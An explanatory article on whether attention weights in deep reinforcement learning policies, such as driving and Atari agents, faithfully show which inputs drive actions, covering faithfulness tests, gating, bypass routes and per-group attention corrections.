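# Attention weights as explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies

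## Policies, attention layers and what an explanation claims

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. The trained network, or policy, may drive a simulated car, play a video game or steer a robot, but its output doesn't include reasons for its choices. Some policies contain an attention layer, a component that multiplies each of its inputs by a non-negative weight and outputs the sum. When the inputs have names, such as "nearby vehicles" or "route", people who build or inspect these systems often read the weights as a list of what the policy relies on. This requires no extra computation, since the policy already calculates the weights for every decision. Researchers disagree about whether this reading is correct, partly because the evidence is mixed and partly because "explanation" can refer to several different claims.

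*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they try to explain a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour, or a single action. An attention weight applies to one moment, so if it explains anything, it explains a single action.

### Learning from reward alone

A driving policy might decide ten times a second whether to brake. Its inputs fall into three feature groups, which are named sets of related measurements: road geometry (lane edges and the curve of the road ahead), nearby vehicles (their positions and speeds) and the route (the next few points the car should pass through). The policy computes a probability of braking from these inputs.

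After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compares driving policies that differ only in their reward. Under its "minimal" scheme, the policy loses 1 point for colliding, leaving the road or running a red light, loses 0.2 for straying from the route, and gains 0.2 for each step on which it makes progress.

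Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after fifteen steps and 0.84 after seventeen. A value function V(s) estimates the policy's expected return from situation s onwards.

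Actor-critic methods train the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) side by side. Suppose the critic puts the current situation at 5.0. The car brakes, receives no reward on that step, and lands in a situation that the critic puts at 6.0. The surprise is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = 0 + 0.99 × 6.0 − 5.0 = 0.94.

Because δ is positive, the training rule shifts the network's parameters so that braking becomes more probable in situations like the first one. A negative δ would make it less probable. The shift is proportional to δ times the gradient of log π(a|s), the log-probability of the action taken. The training rule also uses δ to correct the critic's estimate.

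This rule adjusts every learned number in the policy, including those in the attention layer, and contains no term for road geometry, vehicles or the route. The designer's choice of reward affects which inputs are useful, but nobody specifies which ones matter. If two groups of inputs carry the same information throughout training, a policy that uses either one can earn the same reward.

The actor and critic often share one network and differ only in their output layers. An attention layer in the shared part serves both, so a group may receive weight because it helps predict the return, even if it hardly helps choose the action.

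### Good scores for the wrong reasons

The main reason to want explanations of such policies is that an agent can score well with a bad strategy. A clear example comes from Pong, the video game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. The computer-controlled enemy always follows the ball, so its paddle's position shows where the ball is. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that standard deep agents scored well, and that importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that matter to a decision, suggested sensible reasons for their moves. But when the researchers hid the enemy, the agents could not catch the ball.

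Some of the failure may come from unfamiliarity, since a screen without an enemy is unlike anything in training. This is less of a concern with another variant that Delfosse and colleagues used, where the enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They were also able to correct the fault in their own, more transparent agents by removing the enemy's position from the concepts available for choosing an action. The agents that failed were convolutional networks without an attention layer, so the case isn't evidence against attention weights in particular. It does show that an agent can have a good score and a reasonable-looking map and still rely on a shortcut. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes such a map that leads outside reviewers to think an agent "understands" that it should send the ball behind the enemy.

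Pong is probably not an exception. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. They found large drops in performance across several algorithms and network designs, whereas humans show no such drop. Among language-model agents the problem can be milder. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes how an irrelevant cue in a question can make an agent call a tool it doesn't need, such as a web search for a mathematics problem. The agent then ignores the result and answers correctly, so the reward does not reflect the mistake.

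An explanation that named the inputs behind each action would expose these habits before deployment. *ReCCoVER* (2022) aims to do this without attention weights, by looking for situations in which a policy depends on a harmful spurious correlation and proposing a different subset of features for the policy to use there. An attention layer seems to provide the same information without extra work.

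### What the layer computes

Each feature group g enters the layer as a vector, called a token. From it the layer computes two further vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a key k_g, which determines how much weight the group gets, and a value v_g, which holds the content that the layer passes on. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value function.) The layer compares the keys with a query q. In the simplest design the query is itself a learned vector, as in the text classifiers of Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. Three steps follow:

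score: s_g = q·k_g / √d

weights: a = softmax(s), that is, a_g = exp(s_g) / Σ_h exp(s_h)

output: z = Σ_g a_g v_g

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by the square root of d keeps the scores from growing with d. The query may be fixed after training, but the keys depend on the current inputs, so the weights change from moment to moment.

Suppose nearby vehicles score 2, road geometry 1 and the route 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the total gives:

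| Feature group | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby vehicles | 2 | 0.665 |
| Road geometry | 1 | 0.245 |
| Route | 0 | 0.090 |

The output is z = 0.665 v_vehicles + 0.245 v_road + 0.090 v_route, and later layers turn z into a probability of braking.

Because the weights must sum to 1, each group's weight depends on the scores of all the groups. If the traffic clears and the score for nearby vehicles falls from 2 to 0, the weights become 0.576 for road geometry and 0.212 each for nearby vehicles and the route. The route's weight more than doubles, although nothing about the route has changed.

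Working systems are larger than the three-group example. The policies that Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied take in 280 tokens, of which 200 describe the road, 40 other road users, 25 traffic lights, 10 the route and 5 the car itself. Sixteen learned queries each produce their own weights over all 280 tokens. The driving policy in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) can run several attention computations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Reducing all these weights to one number per group requires choices that the three-group example doesn't show.

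Some reinforcement learning papers also use the word "attention" for saliency maps, which score each input by taking gradients of the output or by perturbing the input and observing how the output changes. A network can have a saliency map without having an attention layer, whereas an attention weight is a number that the network multiplies by when computing its action. Results about saliency maps therefore need not apply to attention weights, or vice versa.

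### Three claims in one number

Suppose a display shows "nearby vehicles: 0.665" as the car brakes. A reader could take this to mean that the attention layer gave nearby vehicles a weight of 0.665, that the decision to brake depended on them, or that a good driver would have based the decision on them. These claims need different evidence, but people often confuse them.

Anyone can read the layer's weight of 0.665 on nearby vehicles directly from the computation. We can learn much from such measurements. Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that route tokens received 33.5% of the weight in a policy with the minimal reward and 7.1% in one whose reward ignored the route (the latter figure rests on only three driving scenarios). They explicitly set aside whether the weights explain decisions, yet they also say that a model without a route incentive "has no reason to monitor route waypoints" and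 that the weights reflect this. But a policy monitors the route only if its actions depend on it, and the weights alone don't settle whether they do.

Reliance on a group here means how much the policy's action changes when that group's input changes and the rest stays fixed. Suppose a car has stopped fifteen metres ahead and the policy gives braking a probability of 0.92. We then replace the vehicle measurements with those of an empty road, keep the other two groups fixed, and run the network again. If the probability falls to 0.10, reliance on nearby vehicles is 0.82. If changing only the route lowers it to 0.90, reliance on the route is 0.02. Both figures apply only to that moment and the replacement chosen. Moving the stopped car ten metres further away, instead of removing it, would give a smaller figure for nearby vehicles.

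Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, measured something very close to this on PlanT 2.0, a driving model that learned by imitating a rule-based driver, not from reward. They removed one object at a time from a simulated scene and recorded the change in the planned speed and path. An object counts as relevant if its removal shifts the speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. These thresholds are the 99th percentiles of the noise produced by listing the same objects in a different order. The study tracks both outputs because a slow car ahead may change the speed on a single-lane road but only the path on a wider one, where the model can pull out to overtake.

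One can judge whether a good driver would use the group without examining the network. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out that earlier checks of attention in PlanT made this kind of judgement. One check gave a rule-based driver only the most-attended object and measured how well the driver avoided collisions. Another compared the most-attended object with human annotators' judgements of which objects could be critical to safety. Neither measured how the object affected PlanT's own output.

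In practice, one of the three claims can be true when another is false. The Pong agents depended on the enemy's paddle, even though a coach would not recommend relying on it, and a layer can put a large weight on a group that hardly affects the action.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Research on language models uses two terms to distinguish the last two claims. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. They illustrate the difference with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights never reflect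 how the model decides.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. An engineer who sees attention of 0.665 on nearby vehicles and finds it reasonable has judged plausibility, not faithfulness. The attention layer is part of the network, but its faithfulness must still be shown, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof. They also think that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

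"How the model reached its output" is still too vague to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more definite criterion, under which scores are faithful if they predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens under a stated family of interventions, and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. The second condition matters for the driving policy. If the inputs are relative positions, overwriting a vehicle's measurements with zeros places it at the car's own location instead of removing it, a situation that did not occur in training.

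Even with the interventions fixed, reasonable tests can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests are sufficiency, which measures how much the model's score drops when only the named inputs remain (smaller is better), and comprehensiveness, which measures the drop when the named inputs are removed (larger is better).

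A made-up scene shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. The route turns off the main road into a sharp bend, and a truck has stopped on the main road beyond the turning. With all its inputs, the policy brakes with probability 0.90. With only the vehicle measurements, the probability is 0.85, because of the truck. With only the road geometry, it is 0.30, because without the route the policy cannot tell that the car will take the bend. Removing only the vehicle measurements gives 0.80. Removing only the road geometry gives 0.40, because the bend is missing from the input and the route avoids the truck. "Nearby vehicles" is the better explanation by sufficiency, since keeping only that input lowers the probability by 0.05, compared with 0.60 for road geometry. "Road geometry" is better by comprehensiveness, since removing it lowers the probability by 0.50, compared with 0.10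 for nearby vehicles.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves such choices open, and that whoever picks a test must justify it by the use they have in mind. Comprehensiveness is the more natural choice for finding shortcuts. Applied to a single group, it is the same as reliance on that group, and removing the input the Pong agents depended on revealed their shortcut.

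## Designing a policy whose attention can be read by feature group

The three-group driving policy has one token per group, a single query, and a softmax, and its inputs affect the action only through the attention layer. Working policies differ from it on each of these points. The designer makes these choices before training, and they limit what anyone can conclude from a weight of 0.665 on nearby vehicles.

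### What goes into a token

An attention weight multiplies a whole token, so it can't show which of the token's measurements the policy uses. Suppose the vehicle token holds each car's distance, speed and paint colour. The matrix that turns the token into a value vector may learn to drop the colour or to keep it, and the attention weight could be the same in both cases. If someone will later need to check whether the policy uses colour, colour needs its own token.

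Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, used the smallest possible groups, giving every sensor reading its own token. In their simplest task, a policy swings a pole upright on a moving cart, using five readings of the cart's and the pole's position and speed. One shared network processes all five and must identify each reading's sensor from the reading's history and the previous action. The policy scored 472 on average, against 593 for an ordinary network, though scores varied widely between episodes. Tang and Ha attributed the gap to the time this identification takes. They accepted the lower score because they wanted a policy that still works when the readings arrive in shuffled order. A designer who always knows which reading is which can instead attach a fixed label to each token.

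Giving each object its own token is a compromise. In *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, Leurent and Mercat (2019) trained a policy to cross a simulated intersection with up to 15 vehicles in view. Each token contains one vehicle's position, velocity and heading, and the same encoder processes every token. The policy can therefore handle any number of vehicles in any order, and a reader can see which vehicle received the weight. To get a figure for "nearby vehicles" as a group, the reader has to add up the weights on their tokens, and many small weights can make a large sum.

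However the features are grouped, the groups must stay separate until the attention layer applies its weights. If an earlier layer mixes them, the token called "route" may contain information about vehicles. Image-based policies often have this problem. Pham and Cangelosi (2025, *Pay Attention to What and Where?*) point out that the windows of a convolutional network usually overlap, so one object can appear in several features and the attention map is displaced from the objects on the screen. Their design uses non-overlapping windows before the attention layer and overlapping ones after it. *Ignorance is Bliss* (2023) reports that a learned mask generally worked better on raw pixels than on encoded features, possibly because the first layer's output already included information from background distractors.

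### Where the query comes from

With a fixed learned query, as in Tang and Ha's policy, each group's score depends only on that group's own token. A truck's appearance therefore can't raise the route's score. It can still change the route's weight through the softmax, but anyone who logs the scores can see which group's input caused the change.

Leurent and Mercat instead compute the query from the state of the policy's own car. The score of an approaching truck then depends on both vehicles, so the same truck may get a high score when the car is rolling towards the junction and a low one when it has stopped. This suits driving, where danger depends on both vehicles, but it means a rise in the truck's weight can now result from a change in the car. Their trained policy has two attention heads, one of which put its weight on vehicles from the left and the other on vehicles ahead and to the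 right. Weight tended to increase as a vehicle came closer, and in one scene it dropped once a vehicle turned out of the way. Over 120 seeds, the policy earned more reward than two networks without attention. But the patterns in the weights come from example scenes, and Leurent and Mercat did not measure whether the actions depended on the vehicles with the most weight.

A query can also come from memory, as in an Atari agent by Mott and colleagues (2019). The weights then depend on earlier frames as well as the current one.

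A third option is a set of learned queries, or latent vectors, like the sixteen in the driving policies of Benabdelouahad and colleagues. In *FLEET* (2026), which trains a simulated racing car using a camera that records changes in brightness, one latent vector concentrated on the area next to the car and another on distant parts of the scene. Each latent vector gives the road a separate weight, and later layers may use some vectors more than others.

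### Competing weights and independent gates

A softmax divides a fixed total among the groups, whereas a gate computes each group's weight separately, usually by passing its score s through the sigmoid function 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which gives a number between 0 and 1. The table adds gates to the earlier driving example, in which the vehicle score falls from 2 to 0 when the traffic clears.

| Feature group | Softmax, traffic | Softmax, clear road | Gate, traffic | Gate, clear road |
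|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby vehicles | 0.665 | 0.212 | 0.881 | 0.500 |
| Road geometry | 0.245 | 0.576 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Route | 0.090 | 0.212 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The gates for road geometry and the route do not change, so if the query is fixed, a change in a gate points to a change in that group's own input. With a softmax, only comparisons between groups at the same moment are reliable.

A softmax also can't give every group a low weight, because its weights must sum to one. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a simple task in which a model must output zero until a trigger appears, and then output the average of the tokens so far. He proved that any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its weight on a fixed, empty token whenever there is no trigger. A model whose weights don't have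 to sum to one can solve the task without doing this. A driving policy that has no empty token may have to put the spare weight on a named group, which a reader could mistake for reliance on that group. Adding an empty token would let the policy put the spare weight there instead.

The evidence for gates is mixed, though. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that language models with unnormalised sigmoid weights had no attention sink and predicted text about as well as those with softmax. But *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) cites several studies in which softmax attention generally trained more stably and performed better than unnormalised alternatives.

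The size of a gate also means little by itself, because halving the gate and doubling the length of the value vector leaves the output unchanged. A penalty that pushes gates towards zero is meant to fix this by leaving only the necessary gates open. In *Dueling World Models* (2026), which used gates to select parts of a learned representation, the penalty failed because the gates shrank almost uniformly and the rest of the network could compensate.

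*From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) opens all gates at the start of training so that the network can use every input before it learns which ones it doesn't need. When the designer knows that certain inputs are necessary, the method holds their gates at 1 throughout training. Readers need to know which gates were fixed, because these reflect the designer's knowledge rather than anything the policy learned.

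### Soft weights and hard selection

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, and an input with a weight of 0.02 can still change the action if its value vector is long. Hard selection avoids this by discarding some inputs.

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent that plays a car racing game this way. It cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches. For each patch, a softmax assigns weights to all the patches that sum to one, and the agent keeps the ten patches that receive the most total weight. It passes only their positions, twenty numbers in all, to a small recurrent network that chooses the action. Gradients can't pass through the top-ten selection, so they trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries out variations of its 3,667 parameters.

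The agent averaged 914 points, above the 900 that counts as solving the game, and the patches it kept lay mostly on the road's edges. It also coped well with irrelevant visual changes. When the researchers changed the colours of the road and grass, it scored 866, while a standard convolutional agent fell from 865 to 505.

The agent's actions depend on more than the ten selected patches. The other 519 patches also vote, so they help determine which positions the controller receives, and the recurrent network remembers earlier frames. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced the grass with random noise and trained a new agent from scratch. It selected only noise and never the road, yet still scored 577. They describe its policy as noise-avoiding, and presumably the positions of the noisy patches revealed where the road wasn't. Someone looking at the highlighted patches would think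 that the agent was ignoring the road, when it was following it.

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues, 2026) applies hard selection inside the attention layers. For each pair of tokens, the network computes a probability and uses it to draw a 0 or a 1. A 0 removes the link between them before the softmax, so its weight is exactly zero. An extra term in the training objective pushes the share of open routes through the network towards a target, normally 5%. Unlike the top-ten choice, this method works with ordinary gradient training.

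Horsch and colleagues trained on 200 levels of each of ten Procgen games, which generate new levels automatically, and tested on 100 unseen ones. The table gives average returns over ten seeds for four of the games, with and without the masks.

| Game | No masks, training | No masks, unseen | Masks, training | Masks, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 14.42 | 11.32 | 26.51 | 21.61 |
| Dodgeball | 5.33 | 3.85 | 13.24 | 10.95 |
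| Maze | 5.78 | 4.88 | 9.77 | 5.41 |
| Coinrun | 9.68 | 8.42 | 9.51 | 8.84 |

The masked policy did better on unseen levels in all ten games, although the difference was sometimes small. Returns on the training levels also rose in nine of the games, and the gap between training and unseen levels widened in eight, so much of the benefit seems to come from learning the games better. Horsch and colleagues credit the improvement on unseen levels to better generalisation, since the masks remove information that the policy could overfit to, but their results only partly support this explanation.

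A reader of the weights can tell from the masks exactly which links are closed. But the tokens come from a convolutional network, so each describes a patch of the screen and some of its surroundings rather than a named object. The same masks would be easier to interpret if the inputs were named.

### Separate attention for policy and value

An attention layer shared by the actor and critic has to serve both. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, notes that sharing saves computation and can help learning, but that the actor and critic may prefer different features.

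*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured how different these preferences are by giving the actor and critic separate networks and estimating how much information each network's internal features carried. In Procgen, separating the networks left the actor with 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic with 35% more. The actor had 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic had 48% less.

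In their assembly line example, an agent inspects parts and accepts or rejects each one. It can decide by knowing only whether the current part is defective, but to predict its return it also needs to know how many parts are still to come. A shared attention layer could therefore put a large weight on the queue of parts even if the queue never affects a decision.

Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the actor's attention from the critic's in an Atari agent called Mask-Attention A3C. The actor and critic share their early layers, then split into two branches. Each branch computes its own mask, with a sigmoid gate for every location, and multiplies its features by that mask. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent averaged 6,702 points with both masks, 2,728 with neither and about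 2,785 with only one. In Ms. Pac-Man it scored 5,314 with both and 4,573 with neither, while in Breakout the masks made the score slightly worse. These figures are for the best of five training runs, so they may overstate the performance of every version.

The two masks behaved differently. In Seaquest, the submarine must surface when its oxygen gauge runs low. When the researchers painted in a full gauge, the policy mask immediately stopped covering it, while the value mask came to cover the whole gauge some frames later.

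Itaya and colleagues also tested the policy mask by inverting it, replacing each gate M with 1 − M. The average score fell from 6,702 to 281 in Seaquest and by more than 90% in the other five games. The test establishes that the later layers need roughly the mask they trained with. It does not establish the paper's conclusion that the mask marks the areas useful for acting, because a mask of 0.9 everywhere would single out no area, but inverting it would still reduce every feature to a ninth of its usual size and could ruin the policy.

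Not every kind of policy can have separate layers. Leurent and Mercat's network estimates the return of each of three actions (slower, same speed, faster) and takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates are 5, 4 and 3, and removing a distant car changes them to 7, 6 and 5. The car affects the estimates, so its attention weight may be justified, but the policy slows down with or without it.

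### Routes around the weights

A bypass is a route around the attention layer that lets information reach the action without being weighted, so a small attention weight may not mean that a feature group has little influence. The most common bypass is a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Leurent and Mercat add the encoding of the policy's own car to the output of the attention layer, so the car's speed can affect the action even if the car's attention weight is zero.

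Anyone with a diagram of the network can look for bypasses:

1. Draw the network for two successive time steps, so that memory and stacked frames appear as arrows from the first to the second.
2. Pick a feature group and erase the arrow that carries its value vector into the weighted sum, at both time steps.
3. Follow every remaining arrow forward from the group's raw inputs. If one leads to the action, note where it goes.
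4. Ignore arrows to the critic's output, unless the policy chooses its actions by comparing value estimates.

In Leurent and Mercat's network, the test detects the skip connection for the policy's own car but none for the other vehicles. It also detects a route found in every softmax layer, through which a group's key affects the weights of all the other groups. This route is less serious than a skip connection because it can only change how the other groups' contents are mixed. However, the noise experiment of Tang and colleagues suggests that a choice among other inputs can carry plenty of information.

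Memory often lets information bypass the attention weights. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does this deliberately, by sending the current observation through an ordinary network alongside a memory whose input is filtered by attention. In that design, a low weight means an input isn't going into memory, but the policy may still be using it at the current step. Mask-Attention A3C has its memory before the masks, so the features at each location may include information from earlier frames and neighbouring locations.

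Stacked attention layers have a similar effect. Suppose the route token attends to the vehicle token in the first layer, and the second layer gives the route a weight of 1 and vehicles a weight of 0. The action can still depend on the vehicles through the route token. This complicates a result in *Optimizing Energy and Data Collection in UAV-aided IoT Networks* (2026), whose policy flies a drone that collects data from devices on the ground. Most attention went to the device tokens when the operator asked for one objective, and almost all of it went to the token that encodes the preference when the operator asked for the other. The paper concludes that the network filters out irrelevant information about the map. But the weights come from the second attention layer, and by then the preference token may already contain information about the devices.

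Horsch and colleagues account for such detours. They represent each layer's open links as a matrix of zeros and ones, add the identity matrix to include skip connections, and multiply the matrices of successive layers. Each entry of the product is the number of open routes from one input to one output. In the example with the route token, the count for vehicles is 1, although their weight in the last layer is 0.

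Bypasses can also spoil the training of gates. *SWIM* (2026) trains a model to predict an action from the current state and the change in each measurement, but gates only the changes. If the current state is enough to predict the action, the model may not use the changes. Nothing then counteracts the penalty on the gates, so they all close, including those for measurements that matter.

### Named game objects as tokens

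*Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning* (Bramlage and Cortese, 2021) combines several of these choices in agents that play Atari games from lists of named features, such as "ball x" and "player x", instead of pixels. Pong has 8 features, Demon Attack 10 and Asteroids 41, and an agent sees each feature at four successive time steps. Every feature at every time step has its own token, with a label that identifies it.

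Bramlage and Cortese compared a design in which attention only scales each feature by its own weight with one in which each output token can be a weighted mixture of several features. The first design improved slightly at Pong and failed at the other two games, while the second did well at all three. They infer that agents need to combine features, not just select them. However, the first design also lacks the fully connected layer that follows attention in the second, and instead adds up a separate contribution from each feature. It therefore could not represent a rule like "the ball's speed matters only if it is coming towards me". A policy that selects features and then passes them to an ordinary network could represent that rule, so the result is not evidence against designs with one readable weight per feature.

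Bramlage and Cortese identified two patterns in the second agent's attention weights. The agent often combined the same feature at different times, such as "ball x" now and one step earlier, which would give the ball's speed. It also combined features of the same kind, such as "ball x" and "player x", which would give a distance. These interpretations are plausible, but the weights alone don't show that the agent computed a speed or a distance. The agent's policy and value estimate also share nearly all their layers, so the combinations could serve either.

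In another comparison, one agent's weights depended only on the labels. These weights stayed the same from one moment to the next, and the agent still scored nearly as well as the full version. Such weights might describe the policy as a whole, but they can't explain why it moved the paddle up at one moment and down at another. A second agent's weights depended only on the features' current contents. These weights fluctuated, but the agent scored much lower. In Pong, it gave weight to the ball only when the ball was close to a paddle.

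To test how the mixing agent coped with irrelevant inputs, the researchers added features from other copies of the same game, played by a separate agent. These distractors look exactly like the real features but have no connection to the game the mixing agent controls. One extra copy made half of the inputs irrelevant, and three made three quarters of them irrelevant. The mixing agent reached the best scores overall, although a deep convolutional network with far more parameters came close in the harder games. The mixing agent also still performed well in Pong with seven extra copies. Random signals did less harm than copies of the game, probably because they are easier to tell apart from real features.

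The attention maps distinguished the real features from the copies. This is better evidence than a map that looks sensible, because the researchers knew in advance which inputs were useless. This result supports using the weights to separate useless inputs from useful ones in these games, but not to rank the useful ones.

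## Turning raw weights into a score for each feature group

At every timestep, each attention head in the driving policies of Benabdelouahad and colleagues produces 4,480 weights, one for each pairing of 16 queries with 280 tokens. Anyone who wants to know how much weight went to "nearby vehicles" has to reduce these to one number. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an attention layer whose tokens still correspond to named inputs.
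2. Average the weights over heads and queries, which leaves one weight per token.
3. Add up the weights of each group's tokens to get the group's attention share.
4. Correct the share for the number of tokens in the group.
5. Average over the timesteps of each episode, and then over episodes.
6. Compare the result with controls, such as uniform weights, an untrained network and policies trained from other seeds.

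The driving policies are a good worked example because the paper reports numbers for most of these steps, and several of its conclusions change when one of the steps changes.

### Three policies with different rewards

Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared three policies with the same network design, training data and seed but different rewards. All three use the framework from *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025), which recreates recorded traffic scenes. In each scenario, the policy controls acceleration and steering for up to eight seconds, or 80 timesteps.

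The "minimal" reward is the one described earlier. The "basic" reward leaves out its two route terms and keeps only the penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. The "complete" reward adds three terms to the minimal one:

- a gain of 0.2 for a comfortable ride
- a loss of 0.1 for exceeding the speed limit
- a loss of 0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5) for getting too close to another road user

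Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until the car would hit another road user if both kept their current velocities. At a TTC of 0.75 seconds, the policy loses 0.1 reward per timestep.

The three policies drove about equally well, completing between 96.7% and 97.4% of episodes without a failure. But the route's share of attention was 33.5% with the minimal reward, 7.1% with the basic reward, and 16.4% with the complete reward. Benabdelouahad and colleagues conclude that the reward shapes the attention weights in a predictable way.

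### From thousands of weights to one share

The scores use the weights from the first layer, where the 16 queries attend to the tokens. Each token there still contains only its own group's measurements, so it makes sense to add up the weights by group. The next four attention layers mix the 16 outputs with each other, so their weights no longer correspond to named inputs.

Averaging over queries can hide a single query that attends mostly to one feature group. If one of sixteen queries gives other road users 90% of its weight and the other fifteen give them 1% each, the average is 6.6%, the same as if all sixteen gave them 6.6%. In the first case, though, the later layers receive one vector that is almost entirely about other road users, and they may rely on it heavily. The highest share among the queries is therefore worth recording as well as the average.

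The five shares must add up to 1, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues confirmed this at all 3,676 timesteps they recorded for the complete policy. The check catches arithmetic errors but not a mistake in the token order, since the total would still be 1 if someone had counted the last few road tokens as traffic lights. A simple way to check the order is to change one vehicle's speed in the input and see which tokens change.

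### Correcting for group size

The road fills 200 of the 280 tokens, so it would get 71.4% of the weight even if every token got equal weight. The number of road tokens is partly arbitrary, since it is a setting in V-Max. One configuration that Charraut and colleagues tested has 300 road tokens, which would raise the road's share under uniform weights to 78.9%.

The earlier three-group example, where road geometry has a weight of 0.245, shows the same effect. If the designer feeds in the road token twice, the two copies together get a weight of 0.393, although the policy has learned nothing new about the road.

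The standard correction divides a group's share by its fraction of the tokens:

R_g = A_g / (n_g / n)

Here A_g is the attention share, n_g is the number of tokens in the group and n is the total number of tokens. A value of 1 means the group gets the same attention share that uniform weights would give it. In the example, duplicating the road token raises R by 7% for all three groups, so the comparison between them stays the same.

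*Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) uses a similar correction for simulated agents in a social network. The agents try to work out a hidden fact, and each one reads its neighbours' latest guesses through an attention layer. For example, one agent might be linked to 99 others that have no other links, with every agent dividing its weight evenly among itself and its neighbours. The central agent then receives an average weight of 0.495 and each of the others receives 0.255, even though no agent favours another. Multiplying each weight by the number of agents that the agent assigning it can attend to brings every score to exactly 1.

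The table applies the correction to two of the driving policies. The ratios are R, and the shares are averages over 50 scenarios.

| Feature group | Fraction of tokens | Share, complete | Ratio, complete | Share, minimal | Ratio, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 71.4% | 52.1% | 0.73 | 42.7% | 0.60 |
| Other road users | 14.3% | 5.6% | 0.39 | 4.2% | 0.29 |
| Route | 3.6% | 16.4% | 4.6 | 33.5% | 9.4 |

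A group's share is the fraction of the layer's total weight that goes to it, while its ratio measures how heavily the layer weights that group's tokens relative to others. Both are valid ways to rank the groups. In the complete policy, the road has the largest share, but a route token gets over six times as much weight as a road token. The car's own tokens have a ratio of 2.78. By subtraction, traffic lights get about 21% of the weight, which is a ratio of 2.3.

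The correction also changes the interpretation of the basic policy. The route accounts for ten of the 280 tokens, so it would get 3.6% of the attention under uniform weights. The layer gives it 7.1%, about twice as much, though Benabdelouahad and colleagues describe the route as "nearly irrelevant" to this policy.

They also claim that in dangerous moments, the complete policy gives each token for other road users 5 to 8 times as much weight as each road token. The averages in the table point the other way, with a token for other road users getting about half as much weight as a road token (0.39 against 0.73). The claim comes from a single, unusual scenario, so it is little evidence about the policy in general. Even in that scenario's calm phases, other road users got 14.4% of the weight, compared with an average of 3.9% at low risk in the 16 scenarios where the policy's weights followed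 risk most closely. In those 16 scenarios, the average at high risk was 6.8%, still less than half of what uniform weights would give. The road has five times as many tokens, so a per-token ratio of 5 would require the two groups to have equal shares, but the road's share remained by far the largest.

Empty tokens complicate the correction. V-Max reserves 40 tokens for the eight nearest road users at five successive timesteps, and flags whether each entry is valid. If only two cars are nearby, 30 of those tokens are empty. If the empty tokens receive no weight and all the other tokens are in use, the group has 10 tokens out of 250, and a share of 5.6% becomes a ratio of 1.4 instead of 0.39. Other road users would then receive more weight per token than average. An analyst should therefore count the filled tokens at each timestep and check how much weight the empty ones receive.

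### Two other definitions of a group's share

Two other papers from 2026 define the share differently, both for robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. In *SCULPT-VLA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how much weight passes from one group of tokens to another. This is useful when the tokens themselves act as queries, as in most language models. They average over the heads of the final layer and then compute

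A(q, k) = (1/|q|) Σ_{i in q} Σ_{j in k} a_ij

where a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and |q| is the number of tokens in group q. The result is the share of its weight that an average token in group q gives to group k. If all 16 queries of the driving policies count as one group, the formula gives the same attention share as before. It has no correction for the size of group k.

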